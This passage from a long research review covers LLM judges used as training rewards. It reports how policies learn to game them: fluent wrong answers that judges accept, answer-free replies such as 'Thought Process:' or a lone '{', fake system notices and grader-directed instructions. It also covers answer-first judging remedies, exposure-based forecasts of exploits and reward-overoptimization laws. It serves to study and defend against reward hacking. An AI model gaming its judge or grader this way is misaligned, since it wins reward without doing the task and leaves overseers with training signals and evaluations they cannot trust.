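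A hard benchmark is not necessarily risky, though. On the hardest problems in MATH, Qwen3-4B with full reasoning was right 64% of the time, and the gap before training was only 0.09. Zhou suggests estimating the risk before training by multiplying the judge's initial false-positive rate by the policy's error rate. This product ranked the settings in the right order. It nearly equals the starting gap because a lenient judge rejects few right answers. Computing it requires a sample of questions with known answers. Llama-3.1-8B initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, and training it on its own verdicts produced the same kind of inflation, but weaker.

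### Other judges fell for the same errors

If the policy had learned only the quirks of its own judge, a different judge should have caught the errors. Zhou had several models score the 4-billion-parameter policy's answers before and after the first round of training. The last two columns show how much more often each judge accepted right answers than wrong ones, in percentage points.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | Lead of right answers, before | After |
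|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% | 31 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 27 | 8 |
| Gemma-3-12B, from Google | 76% | 92% | 21 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 36 | 10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 38 | 17 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% | 31 | 9 |

These figures come from the run in which the panel was fooled least. Every judge accepted more errors after training. Llama's rate of accepting errors rose by only 9 points, but its rate of accepting right answers fell from 75% to 65%, so it lost most of its ability to tell the two apart.

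Requiring all three model families to agree hardly helped. The panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers, compared with 57% for Llama alone, and would have accepted 47% if the judges' mistakes had been independent. Zhou explains this with a model in which every judge responds to the same signal, how plausible an answer looks. If each judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer, so is any panel whose voting rule counts each acceptance in an answer's favour. This result is a theorem, but it relies on the assumption of a single shared signal. The judges' verdicts on wrong answers had correlations of 0.29 to 0.38, which is consistent with some shared signal but leaves plenty of room for other influences.

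When Zhou trained the policy on the panel's unanimous verdict, the share of wrong answers that the whole panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and accuracy did not change. Qwen3-14B had no part in that reward, yet the share of wrong answers it accepted also rose, from 56% to 85%.

The run closest to using a frozen, independent judge trained the Qwen policy on Llama's verdicts. After training, the gap was 0.40 ± 0.09, compared with 0.61 on the same sample of questions when the policy judged itself. Llama's rates in the table imply a gap of roughly 0.3 before training, so training may have added only about 0.1. In this experiment, a judge from another developer was harder to exploit, but it had a large gap even before training.

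### Gemma runs and selection without training

Zhou also ran the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, using five random seeds. In three runs, the judge's acceptance rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, and the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. In the other two runs, the acceptance rate ended at 60% and 64%. Accuracy stayed between 23% and 25% in all five. The same setup can therefore lead to exploitation in only some runs, and five runs are too few to estimate how often it happens.

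In the affected Gemma runs, the outputs got much longer, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. In the Qwen runs, the accepted errors got shorter, so a length filter would not catch the errors in both. A Qwen3-4B judge that re-scored three of the Gemma runs also accepted more wrong answers in the two affected ones, 62% and 64%, up from 35%. In the unaffected run, it still accepted about a third.

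Simply picking the judge's favourites has a similar effect. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, with its normal reasoning switched on. Zhou picked the program that the model itself judged best and ran hidden tests on it. The gap between the judge's acceptance and the test results grew from 0.20 with one program to choose from to 0.59 with 16. The share of chosen programs that passed the tests only rose from 27% to 29%.

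These coding results matter because nobody had weakened the policy on purpose. They also show how much the judge's prompt can matter. Under a strict prompt, Llama rejected so many programs that the gap was −0.11. Under a more lenient prompt, the gap for the same programs was +0.72.

### Making the judge answer first

A proposed answer can mislead a judge about a problem that the judge could solve alone. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on ten maths questions, each with two candidate answers shown in both orders. GPT-4 approved a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 cases. When told to solve the problem before grading, it still approved a wrong answer in 6 cases, often by repeating the mistake in front of it. When GPT-4 wrote its own answer in a separate session and then graded with that answer as a reference, the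 number fell to 3.

Zhou tested the same idea on answers from a policy that had trained against the judge. The standard prompt already asked the judge to solve each problem independently, and a stronger version told it to recompute the answer and reject the candidate if unsure. With the stronger prompt, the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers in the 128-question sample. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's, and accepted the candidate only if the two answers matched. The judge could see the candidate throughout. Under this procedure, it accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers and got the right answer itself 97% of the time.

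On a sample of this size, 1.2% is about one wrong answer, but a larger test supports the result. Qwen3-4B solved all 1,319 test problems without seeing the candidate answers. Accepting only the candidates that matched its answers let through about 1% of the wrong ones and 97% of the right ones. Answering first also cut Llama's false-positive rate to 3.5%.

The rule works because the verdict no longer depends on how the candidate reads. A polished explanation can win approval only by changing the judge's own answer. Zhou states the resulting limit as an independence bound. Let s be the share of problems that the judge solves, counting only those that the policy got wrong. To accept a wrong answer, the judge must have arrived at the same wrong answer, so it must have failed the problem too:

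false-positive rate ≤ 1 − s

With s = 0.93, the judge can accept at most 7% of the wrong answers. The measured rate is lower because two solvers who both fail a problem usually end up with different numbers. The bound also implies that a judge that solves 93% of the problems but accepts 72% of the wrong answers can't be comparing them with an answer it worked out independently.

Zhou concludes that the order matters, not whether the judge can see the candidate. But having the judge answer first changed other things too. The judge that recomputed could still give any verdict, while the verdict for the judge that answered first depended on whether its answer matched the candidate's. The space each judge had to reason may also have contributed. Zhou capped the ordinary judge at 256 tokens, whereas the independent solver in the Gemma runs had reasoning switched on and up to 2,048 tokens. A fairer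 comparison would give both judges the same token limit.

When the independent solver was used as the reward, it accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers in three Qwen runs. In three Gemma runs it accepted about 0.5% of wrong answers, all from a single ambiguous question. One of the three Gemma seeds had shown no inflation with the ordinary judge either, so only two Gemma runs provide evidence that the solver prevents inflation.

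Accuracy stayed flat in the Qwen runs with this reward. An independent solver in effect provides a model-written answer key, and even the real answer key had added only 3 points. The remedy stops the reward from inflating, but it can't make up for the limits of the training method.

### What the remedy needs

The judge has to be able to solve the problems that the policy gets wrong, and these are usually harder than average. A judge that solves 90% of all problems but only 60% of the ones the policy misses could accept up to 40% of the policy's errors.

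The false-positive rate also depends on the form of the answer. GSM8K answers are numbers, so two wrong answers rarely match. With only two options, as in choosing the better of two images, a judge that picks the wrong one always matches a policy that picked the wrong one, so the false-positive rate is exactly 1 − s. The listener's untuned base model predicted people's votes with 57% accuracy, and an answer-first judge with the same accuracy would accept 43% of the wrong choices.

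Programs are even harder to judge, because two correct programs can look different. In the coding experiment, Zhou had the judge sketch its own solution before scoring the candidate. With Qwen3-8B as judge, this cut the gap after choosing among 16 programs from 0.38 to 0.23, a much smaller improvement than matching gave on GSM8K. With the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64.

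A much stronger judge can have the same problem. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to judge short Python programs by another Claude model. Over 12 rounds, a search loop kept the two best-scoring programs and asked for new versions. Half of the score came from tests that the loop could see, and half came from the judge. Gozel then counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed a set of hidden tests. There were 96 programs in each run, and two runs for each kind of judge:

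| Task | Ordinary judge | Judge that answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Parsing written durations | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the interval task, the ordinary judge found the faulty line, described what it did, and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. Having the judge solve the task before scoring fixed this completely. On the duration task, the judge's own solution wrongly accepted badly formed input, and one run ended with programs that got exactly the same score on the hidden tests as that solution.

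The success on intervals may have involved some luck, because Opus 4.8 solved that task in only one of three attempts in a separate check. The judge wrote its solution once, before scoring began, so a wrong solution would have been the reference for the whole run. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task all three times, and as an ordinary judge it was barely fooled. Gozel recommends checking beforehand whether the judge can solve the tasks, which cost a few pence per judge here. The study covers only four small tasks, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses such judges.

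*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found a similar threshold without any optimisation against the judge. Eleven models graded answers with and without their own answer to the same question as a reference. On MMLU Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the reference improved grading only for models that got more than half of the questions right. Without it, the share of answers each model marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct, averaged over three sets of tasks.

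Most developers don't use the remedy of making the judge answer first. Gozel examined 24 default judge set-ups in eight popular evaluation toolkits, and none did this. Nine told the judge to work through the problem with the candidate answer already in view, and Zhou's judge accepted 72% of errors when prompted that way.

### How far the result carries

The weakest part of Zhou's evidence is its handicapped policy. The model can solve 93% of the problems but got 80% wrong without its reasoning, and the gap was small once its reasoning was restored. No developer would train a model this way. But the low accuracy is realistic for a model working at the edge of its ability, and people most want a judge for problems that have no answer key and that the policy often gets wrong. The coding results also suggest that the effect doesn't need an artificial handicap, since the policy there reasoned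 normally and was right about 30% of the time.

The main runs also used the policy's own model as the judge, which is probably a bad choice. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan et al., 2025) compared solvers and verifiers among 37 models on nine benchmarks. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from their own family, and they missed more errors when their solutions were more like the solver's. Verifiers from another family helped most. Zhou's results only partly fit this. Training on Llama's verdicts gave a smaller gap, but Gemma accepted more of the Qwen policy's errors than Qwen did, even before training.

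Most of the models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters. Stronger judges make fewer mistakes on school maths, but they have the same weakness on harder material. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, included a problem that asked for a proof of a false statement. Human graders gave the invented proofs zero, but nearly every frontier judge gave them at least 0.9 out of 1. In Gozel's experiment, a strong judge also approved a bug, although the loop there selected programs and did not train a model.

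Some judges work as rewards without a reference answer. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on Countdown, a task of combining given numbers to reach a target, using verdicts from a fixed copy of the model as the reward. The policy improved by about 20% with the most explicit of four judge prompts, the same as with a formal checker, but it found ways to fool the judge with the other three.

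Countdown solutions are unusually easy to judge because the question contains the target, so the judge only has to do the arithmetic and compare the result. The judge also saw only the proposed solution, without any explanation that might sway it. Simonds and colleagues then tried integration problems, where checking an answer by differentiating is often easier than finding it. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, a policy's score rose from 50% to 67% on problems from a student integration contest, although GPT-4o itself scored only 42%. The independence bound does not apply to such a judge, because it can check answers it could not have found. The risk of rewarding plausible errors is greatest where checking is about as hard as solving, or where the judge skips the check and goes by how the answer looks.

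### Judges that have the answer

A judge that is given the right answer doesn't need to be able to find it. Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, observed that models with a reference answer could accurately grade answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. In the acceptance formula, the reference lowers the false-positive rate, so a convincing error gets little reward. The listener reward doesn't use a verdict, and its weights keep every well-formatted wrong choice below every right one.

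Other information can help in the same way. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, changed only what the judge could see. In one example, an assistant read three passages about house extensions and replied that they didn't give the cost of adding a second floor. A judge that saw only this cautious reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When given the passages, it pointed to the one with the price range.

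On a larger set of claims, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 in balanced accuracy without the source text and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on faulty claims and on sound claims, so guessing scores 0.5. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but showing a judge the source improved its score much more than using a more expensive one did.

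Kumar and colleagues found that a reference answer helped on questions with a single right answer but hurt on news summaries, where adding a correct reference summary to the original article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article. An article has many acceptable summaries, so a good one may differ from the reference. An answer-first judge would have the same problem with summaries, essays or advice, since its own version would seldom match a good candidate.

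## How does a policy find a judge's weak points during training?

A judge can reward replies that contain no answer, even when it has the correct answer to compare them with. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a training run that collapsed this way. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B. The judge was the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, which read the question, the reference answer and the policy's reply, then answered Yes or No. During the run, the replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the trained policy's replies consisted only of the words "Thought Process:", and nearly all the others were similar opening lines. The judge marked about 90% of these replies correct.

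### Replies without an answer

Zhao and colleagues then gave ten such replies to a range of judges, on about 18,000 questions from five benchmarks. Some were a blank space or a single punctuation mark. The others only introduced a solution, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." or the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese or Spanish. None contains an answer, so a judge should reject them all.

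| Judge | Average acceptance rate | Highest rate for one reply on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on 160,000 graded replies | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with 20,000 opening lines added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

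The right-hand column matters more for training, because a policy needs only one reply that works. Blocking known phrases wouldn't help much, because similar ones can work too. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for ones similar to the replies they already had, and GPT-4o accepted one of these, "Let's do this step by step.", on half of the GSM8K problems.

They suspect that large judges solve the question themselves, compare their own result with the reference, and answer Yes because the two match, whatever the reply was. When they removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate on GSM8K fell from 88% to zero. On a set of open-ended questions it fell only from 62% to 50%, so this can't be the whole explanation. Zhou's remedy also has the judge solve the problem, but it bases the verdict on whether the judge's answer matches the policy's. Telling the judge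 to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts was not a reliable fix, since it lowered Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate from 67% to 51% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 13% to 40%.

Adding examples of the problem to the judge's training data did work. Zhao and colleagues started from an existing set of 160,000 graded replies. They had GPT-4o-mini solve 20,000 of the questions step by step, kept only the first sentence of each solution, which typically restates what the question asks for, and labelled it incorrect. None of these sentences matched the ten test replies, yet a Qwen2.5-7B judge trained on the combined data accepted almost none of the ten. It agreed with human graders about as often as a judge trained without the extra examples, so it had not simply become stricter.

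Most of the improvement came from the original 160,000 examples, which cut the average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. The added sentences mainly removed the remaining weak spots. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, point out that Zhao and colleagues tested the hardened judge only on fixed replies and never used it as a reward. The survey also covers a study in which policies did train against similarly hardened judges. Hardening prevented all eight collapses that the original judges had allowed, but a new search still found short strings that the hardened judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

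### Why a flaw may go unused

A fixed test shows which replies a judge would accept, but a policy can exploit only the replies it produces. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports this difference for two judges, each with 1.5 billion parameters. One was a general reasoning model, and the other was the same model after fine-tuning to check maths answers. Both judges compared a reply with a reference answer only if a rule-based checker had rejected the reply.

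The fine-tuned judge was better at grading a fixed set of answers. It recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rules had missed, up from 49%, and the answers it accepted were more often correct. But it did worse in training. After about 450 steps, the policy's reward jumped, while its accuracy, as measured by GPT-4o on the same kind of outputs, fell steeply. The policy had started to write a lone "{" or long stretches of gibberish.

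This did not happen with the original judge, although in fixed tests that judge accepted meaningless symbols 24% of the time, not far below the fine-tuned judge's 30%. Huang, Zeng and colleagues guess that their policy was too weak to exploit the flaw.

### Multiplying two rates

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this guess into a number that they could compute before training. For each pattern, such as a lone "{", they defined

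exposure = N × (share of responses that show the pattern) × (share of those that the judge accepts)

N is the number of responses in a training step, which was 256 in Lyu and colleagues' runs. Exposure is therefore the expected number of rewarded responses of that type per step at the start of training. GRPO can reinforce a pattern only when the policy produces it and the judge rewards it, so they predicted that the policy would first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure.

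One study trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small chat model, on maths problems with whole-number answers, using the judge's verdict as the only reward. The study tracked 14 patterns, of which 13 came from Huang, Zeng and colleagues and one, an opening line, came from Zhao and colleagues. The patterns include symbols, gibberish, bare claims that the answer is correct, text posing as a system notice, and instructions addressed to the grader.

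The untrained policy almost never wrote these patterns. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses matched one, which gives a total exposure of at most 0.03, or one rewarded response every 36 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some answers replaced by pattern strings. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these doses across three versions of the policy so that every pattern had each dose once. A given judge accepts "{" equally often in all three versions, but the versions write it at very different rates, which separates the effect of frequency from the effect of acceptance.

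To measure both factors, they then took 4,000 samples from each policy at each difficulty level and showed each judge every pattern string alongside 471 problems. They recorded the exposure scores before training.

The 36 main runs used seven judges and lasted 300 steps each. Four judges, including the two that Huang, Zeng and colleagues had compared, were each used to train all three policies, once on hard problems and once on easy ones, for 24 runs. The other three judges were used to train each policy on hard problems only, for nine runs. The last three runs started from a policy without planted patterns. A run counted as exploited when the share of test outputs that showed a given pattern and were wrong but accepted rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks.

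The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure, which is the product of a pattern's frequency and its acceptance rate. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only six runs and was the most frequent in only two. In five runs, it ranked first on neither measure.

This strongly supports the idea, but the 12 runs start from only three policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. The acceptance rate's score of six out of 12 also depends on the doses, because exposure and acceptance would have predicted the same winner if every pattern had been equally frequent. The acceptance rate alone was nearly as good as exposure at predicting which patterns a policy exploits at all, with an AUC of 0.937 against 0.974.

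Exposure also accounts for the result of Huang, Zeng and colleagues. Their fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while the original judge accepted them on 13% and 37%. All three policies trained against the fine-tuned judge exploited it on hard problems. Only one policy exploited the original judge, in the one run where a pattern's exposure exceeded 1.92, the lowest exposure at which any pattern took hold in the main runs. The fine-tuned judge again graded ordinary answers more accurately, at 97.9% compared with 93.3% for the original.

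### Two patterns against each other

With 14 patterns, the planted strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Lyu and colleagues therefore added six runs with only two planted patterns, which together took up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that one factor favoured the wrong pattern. These are the measurements for two of the runs:

| Run | Pattern | Share of responses | Judge accepts | Exposure | First exploited |
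|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Step 40 |
| A | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | Step 50 |
| B | Bare claim that a proof exists | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Step 60 |
| B | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Never |

In run A, about 6.3 of the 256 responses in the first step would be a lone "{", and the judge would reward 4.3 of them. The judge accepts "Thought process:" more readily, but only about 1.7 responses would take that form, and it would reward 1.5 of them. The policy exploited "{" first. In run B, the fake notice was more common than the claim that a proof exists, but the judge usually rejected the notice, and the policy exploited the claim first. Exposure, the expected number of rewarded responses, correctly predicted which form the policy would exploit first in all six runs of this kind. Acceptance rate alone would have given the wrong prediction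 in the four runs like A, and frequency alone in the two like B.

### Why exploitation appeared only on hard problems

A problem counted as hard if the untrained policy had solved it once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it had solved it five to seven times. On hard problems, 12 of the 21 runs with planted patterns led to exploitation. None of the 12 runs on easy problems did, even for patterns with exposures of up to 9.4.

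Part of the reason is the way GRPO scales rewards. Lyu and colleagues sampled eight responses to each problem. If the judge accepts a share q of a group, each accepted response gets the advantage

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

If only one response in eight gets a reward, its advantage is +2.47, and each of the others has −0.35. If six get a reward, each of those six has an advantage of only +0.54. (These values are slightly smaller than in the earlier examples because they use the sample standard deviation.) At the start of training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the responses to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of those to easy ones. An accepted "{" therefore pushed the policy about 2.6 times as strongly on a hard problem as on an easy one.

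On average, training makes a pattern more likely only if the judge accepts it more often than the other responses in its group. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, about three times as often as it accepted an ordinary attempt at a hard problem. On easy problems, honest attempts earned a reward about as often as "{" did, so the policy gained nothing by switching.

The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, which could have contributed to the gap. If difficulty is the main cause, that is unfortunate for anyone using a judge, because a graded score should help most on hard problems, which the policy rarely solves.

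### Onset and takeover

If a pattern takes hold after a roughly fixed number of rewards, doubling its exposure should halve the time to onset. The 12 first exploitations fit this well, with onset at a step close to 280 divided by the exposure. A pattern with an exposure of 2 would take hold around step 140, and one with an exposure of 4 around step 70.

The number of rewards collected before onset varied, though, from 234 to 804 across the exploited patterns. The patterns also collected rewards faster than their exposure implied, because each reward made the pattern more common. The formula gives a rough date at best. For run A, it predicted step 62, with a window from step 33 to step 117, and exploitation started at step 40. In all six two-pattern runs, exploitation started inside the window but earlier than the central prediction.

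Exposure describes the starting policy, so it does not predict what happens after the first exploit. In run A, "Thought process:" began to spread ten steps after "{" and had replaced it by step 300. Early in training, the judge accepted about 22% of responses, so both patterns scored well above average, and "{" grew faster because it was more frequent. Once "{" filled most groups, the average acceptance rate rose towards 69%. Another "{" response was then only average and earned no advantage, while a "Thought process:" response, accepted 86% of the time, still scored above its group's average.

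In all six runs where the policy switched to a later exploit, it moved from a pattern the judge accepted less often to one it accepted more often. The switch also requires the policy to still be producing the later pattern. In one run, the judge accepted a rarer pattern 90% of the time and the dominant one 61%, but the rarer pattern had already disappeared from the policy's outputs, so the other remained dominant.

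Lyu and colleagues also tested the effect of patching a flaw by repeating four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two runs they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the same winner emerged. In the other two they blocked the winner, and the policy exploited a different pattern only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs. Exposure predicted the new winner in one of those two runs. In the other it predicted the fake system notice, which had almost no advantage because the judge accepted it 30% of the time, compared with 26% for everything.

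### What an audit before training can predict

For a known set of short patterns, how often the policy writes each one and how often the judge accepts it predict the first exploit well. Lyu and colleagues also used the 1.92 threshold from their first four judges to predict whether the other three would be exploited at all, and the predictions were right for eight of the nine runs. The audit needs only 4,000 samples, about 5% of the responses in one training run.

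But none of the three control runs without planted patterns led to exploitation within 300 steps. Extending the onset formula far beyond its data would put exploitation past step 10,000 for such a policy. Yet Zhao and colleagues and Huang, Zeng and colleagues saw policies collapse without planted patterns. Their policies were larger and started from base models without chat training, which may write fragments such as a bare opening line more often. Nobody measured the exposure of those policies, so it is unclear whether the formula would have predicted their collapses.

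The patterns are also short strings that replace an answer, and a judge's weakness for well-written arguments is harder to count. Fluent wrong solutions do not have to be planted, since about half of the answers Zhou's untrained policy wrote were wrong ones that the judge accepted. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) came closer to this case in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using judges that grade open-ended answers against written criteria. They added a bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise, certain words, a warm closing wish or a fixed layout, and trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and medical questions with one feature per run.

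The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478, and never found it in the other two. Timing depended on whether the feature tended to occur in successful answers. On instruction following, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers, and exploitation began at step 116. Self-praise was less common in successful answers, and exploitation began at step 478. When a feature appears inside a real answer, the rest of the reward either helps to spread it or works against it. A lone "{" has no surrounding answer to be rewarded, so the policy's exposure to it is simpler to calculate.

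Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found the same dependence with a rule-based checker for arithmetic. They altered it to accept any response that contained a trigger word, even if the answer was wrong. When the trigger was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with that word but still reasoned mostly correctly, and its accuracy levelled off below what it reached with the unaltered checker. When the trigger was "python", the policy learned to write code followed by invented output, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero. Auditing the checker alone would not have revealed this difference, because it always accepts both triggers.

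A low error rate at the start of training doesn't guarantee a good policy either. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one. Egashira and colleagues then halved that range by limiting it to one side of the right answer. This lowered the checker's initial false-positive rate but made the trained policy worse, probably because every checker error now pushed the policy's answers in the same direction.

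Auditing only the policy can also mislead. In one case in *SimHack* (2026), exploitation took over much sooner in a policy that rarely exploited its reward before training than in one that did so more often. *SimHack* argues that a forecast must account for the whole training recipe, including prompt order and learning rate. The result is consistent with the runs of Lyu and colleagues, in which frequency alone was a poor predictor.

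Finally, sampling can miss rare patterns. If a pattern never occurs in 4,000 samples, its exposure is probably below 0.19. That is too low to matter in 300 steps, but by the same onset formula, the pattern would take over at about step 1,600.

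## Does a stronger judge, or a panel of judges, resist longer?

An audit before training can only catch flaws that someone has thought to list. A developer who can't list them all might use a larger judge, or several judges, hoping the policy will take longer to find their errors. Researchers first tested this on learned reward models, which developers train on comparisons between outputs, and later on frozen chat models.

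### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy keeps training against a fixed reward model. Because human judgements would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then trained policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

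The small models' scores kept rising during training, while the gold score rose for a while and then fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold score well:

R = d(α − β log d)

R is the change in the gold score since the start of training. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the starting policy's. α sets how steeply the gold score rises, and β sets how strongly the curve bends back down.

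R peaks where its slope is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1). At about 2.7 times that distance, R has fallen back to zero and all the improvement is gone. For example, with made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at a distance of 4.5, having gained 1.8. With β = 0.3, it peaks at 10.3, having gained 3.1. So a modest cut in β lets a policy train much further before its gold score starts to fall.

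Gao and colleagues found that α was nearly the same for reward models of every size, while β shrank smoothly as they grew. A larger reward model therefore raises the peak and delays the fall, but doesn't prevent it, because the formula turns downward for any β above zero. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to responses drifting away from those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model will keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

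A penalty for drifting from the starting policy did not help. The gold score at any given distance was the same with or without it, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Replacing the reward model during training might help more. If α and β stay constant, splitting the same distance d into k stages, each with a new reward model, adds β × d × log k to the final gold score. Gao and colleagues derived this from the formula but did not test it.

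*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same formula fits methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no equally clean law for the amount of preference data.

### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Wang used eight chat models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families as judges, without training them further as graders. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Each judge was given a GSM8K problem and a solution but no reference answer, and its Yes/No score was the whole reward. GRPO training lasted 150 to 250 steps, with two to four runs for each of 12 pairings. Before training, Wang set each judge's acceptance threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of correct solutions.

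Before reinforcement learning, the small policy solved 33% of 200 held-out problems and the larger one 61%. These are the results, with the judges in order of their initial AUC for each policy:

| Policy | Judge | AUC at the start | Wrong solutions accepted, start | Steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
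| 0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.873 | 22% | 54% | 61% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.808 | 36% | 78% | 59% |
| 1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.702 | 55% | 99% | 47% |
| 1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.697 | 54% | 91% | 44% |
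| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.677 | 56% | 98% | 43% |

Acceptance of the policies' held-out answers rose in all 11 pairings where Wang logged it. No pairing gained more than 4 points of accuracy at any checkpoint, averaged over its runs. Gao and colleagues saw an early phase in which the true score improved, so a developer could in principle have stopped training at the peak. Wang's gains were too small to make that worthwhile. They can be clearly attributed to the judge only for the larger policy, which gained 5.4 points in the answer-key control described earlier.

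This could easily have been missed in the training logs, because the accuracy of the solutions sampled during training rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, sometimes by more than 20 points. In four of these pairings, Wang compared two ways of drawing answers from the policy after 50 steps. Against the Qwen2.5-3B judge, the 1.5B policy had gained 23 points with random sampling, as in training, but only 3.5 points, within the noise, when it always took its most likely next token. Training had mostly made the random samples agree with the answer the policy already favoured. The same thing happened early on when the answer key was the reward.

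Even the best judge, Qwen2.5-7B, eventually accepted about half of the wrong solutions, including the one mentioned earlier that it scored at 0.82. In that problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 8 pictures for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but then wrote 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 instead of 41. The judge had to answer Yes or No immediately, so it had no chance to add up the numbers. Arithmetic slips were about as common under this judge (9 of 40 accepted errors) as under the 1.5B judge (10 of 40).

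Wang measured how deeply a policy exploited a judge by how much the judge's acceptance of wrong solutions rose, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. If a judge accepts 22% of wrong solutions at first and 54% later, the rise is 0.32 out of a possible 0.78, or 41%. Across the 12 pairings, judges with a higher initial AUC tended to be exploited less (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family, the larger judge was also exploited less. Size alone predicted exploitation poorly between families, since the 0.5B policy reached 37% against Qwen2.5-7B, 67% against Llama-3.1-8B and 85% against OLMo-2-7B.

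Wang also tried to predict the depth for three new judges before training against them. Their initial AUCs ranked them correctly, which would happen by chance one time in six. A more elaborate predictor, which had looked best on the first eight pairings, ranked one pair of judges in the wrong order. The AUC result does not hold in every setting. In the study of two 1.5-billion-parameter verifiers described earlier, the policy trained against the better grader in fixed tests collapsed into writing a lone "{". Wang's policies never found such strings, and all the accepted errors that Wang describes are ordinary wrong solutions.

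### The judge's quality or its lead over the policy?

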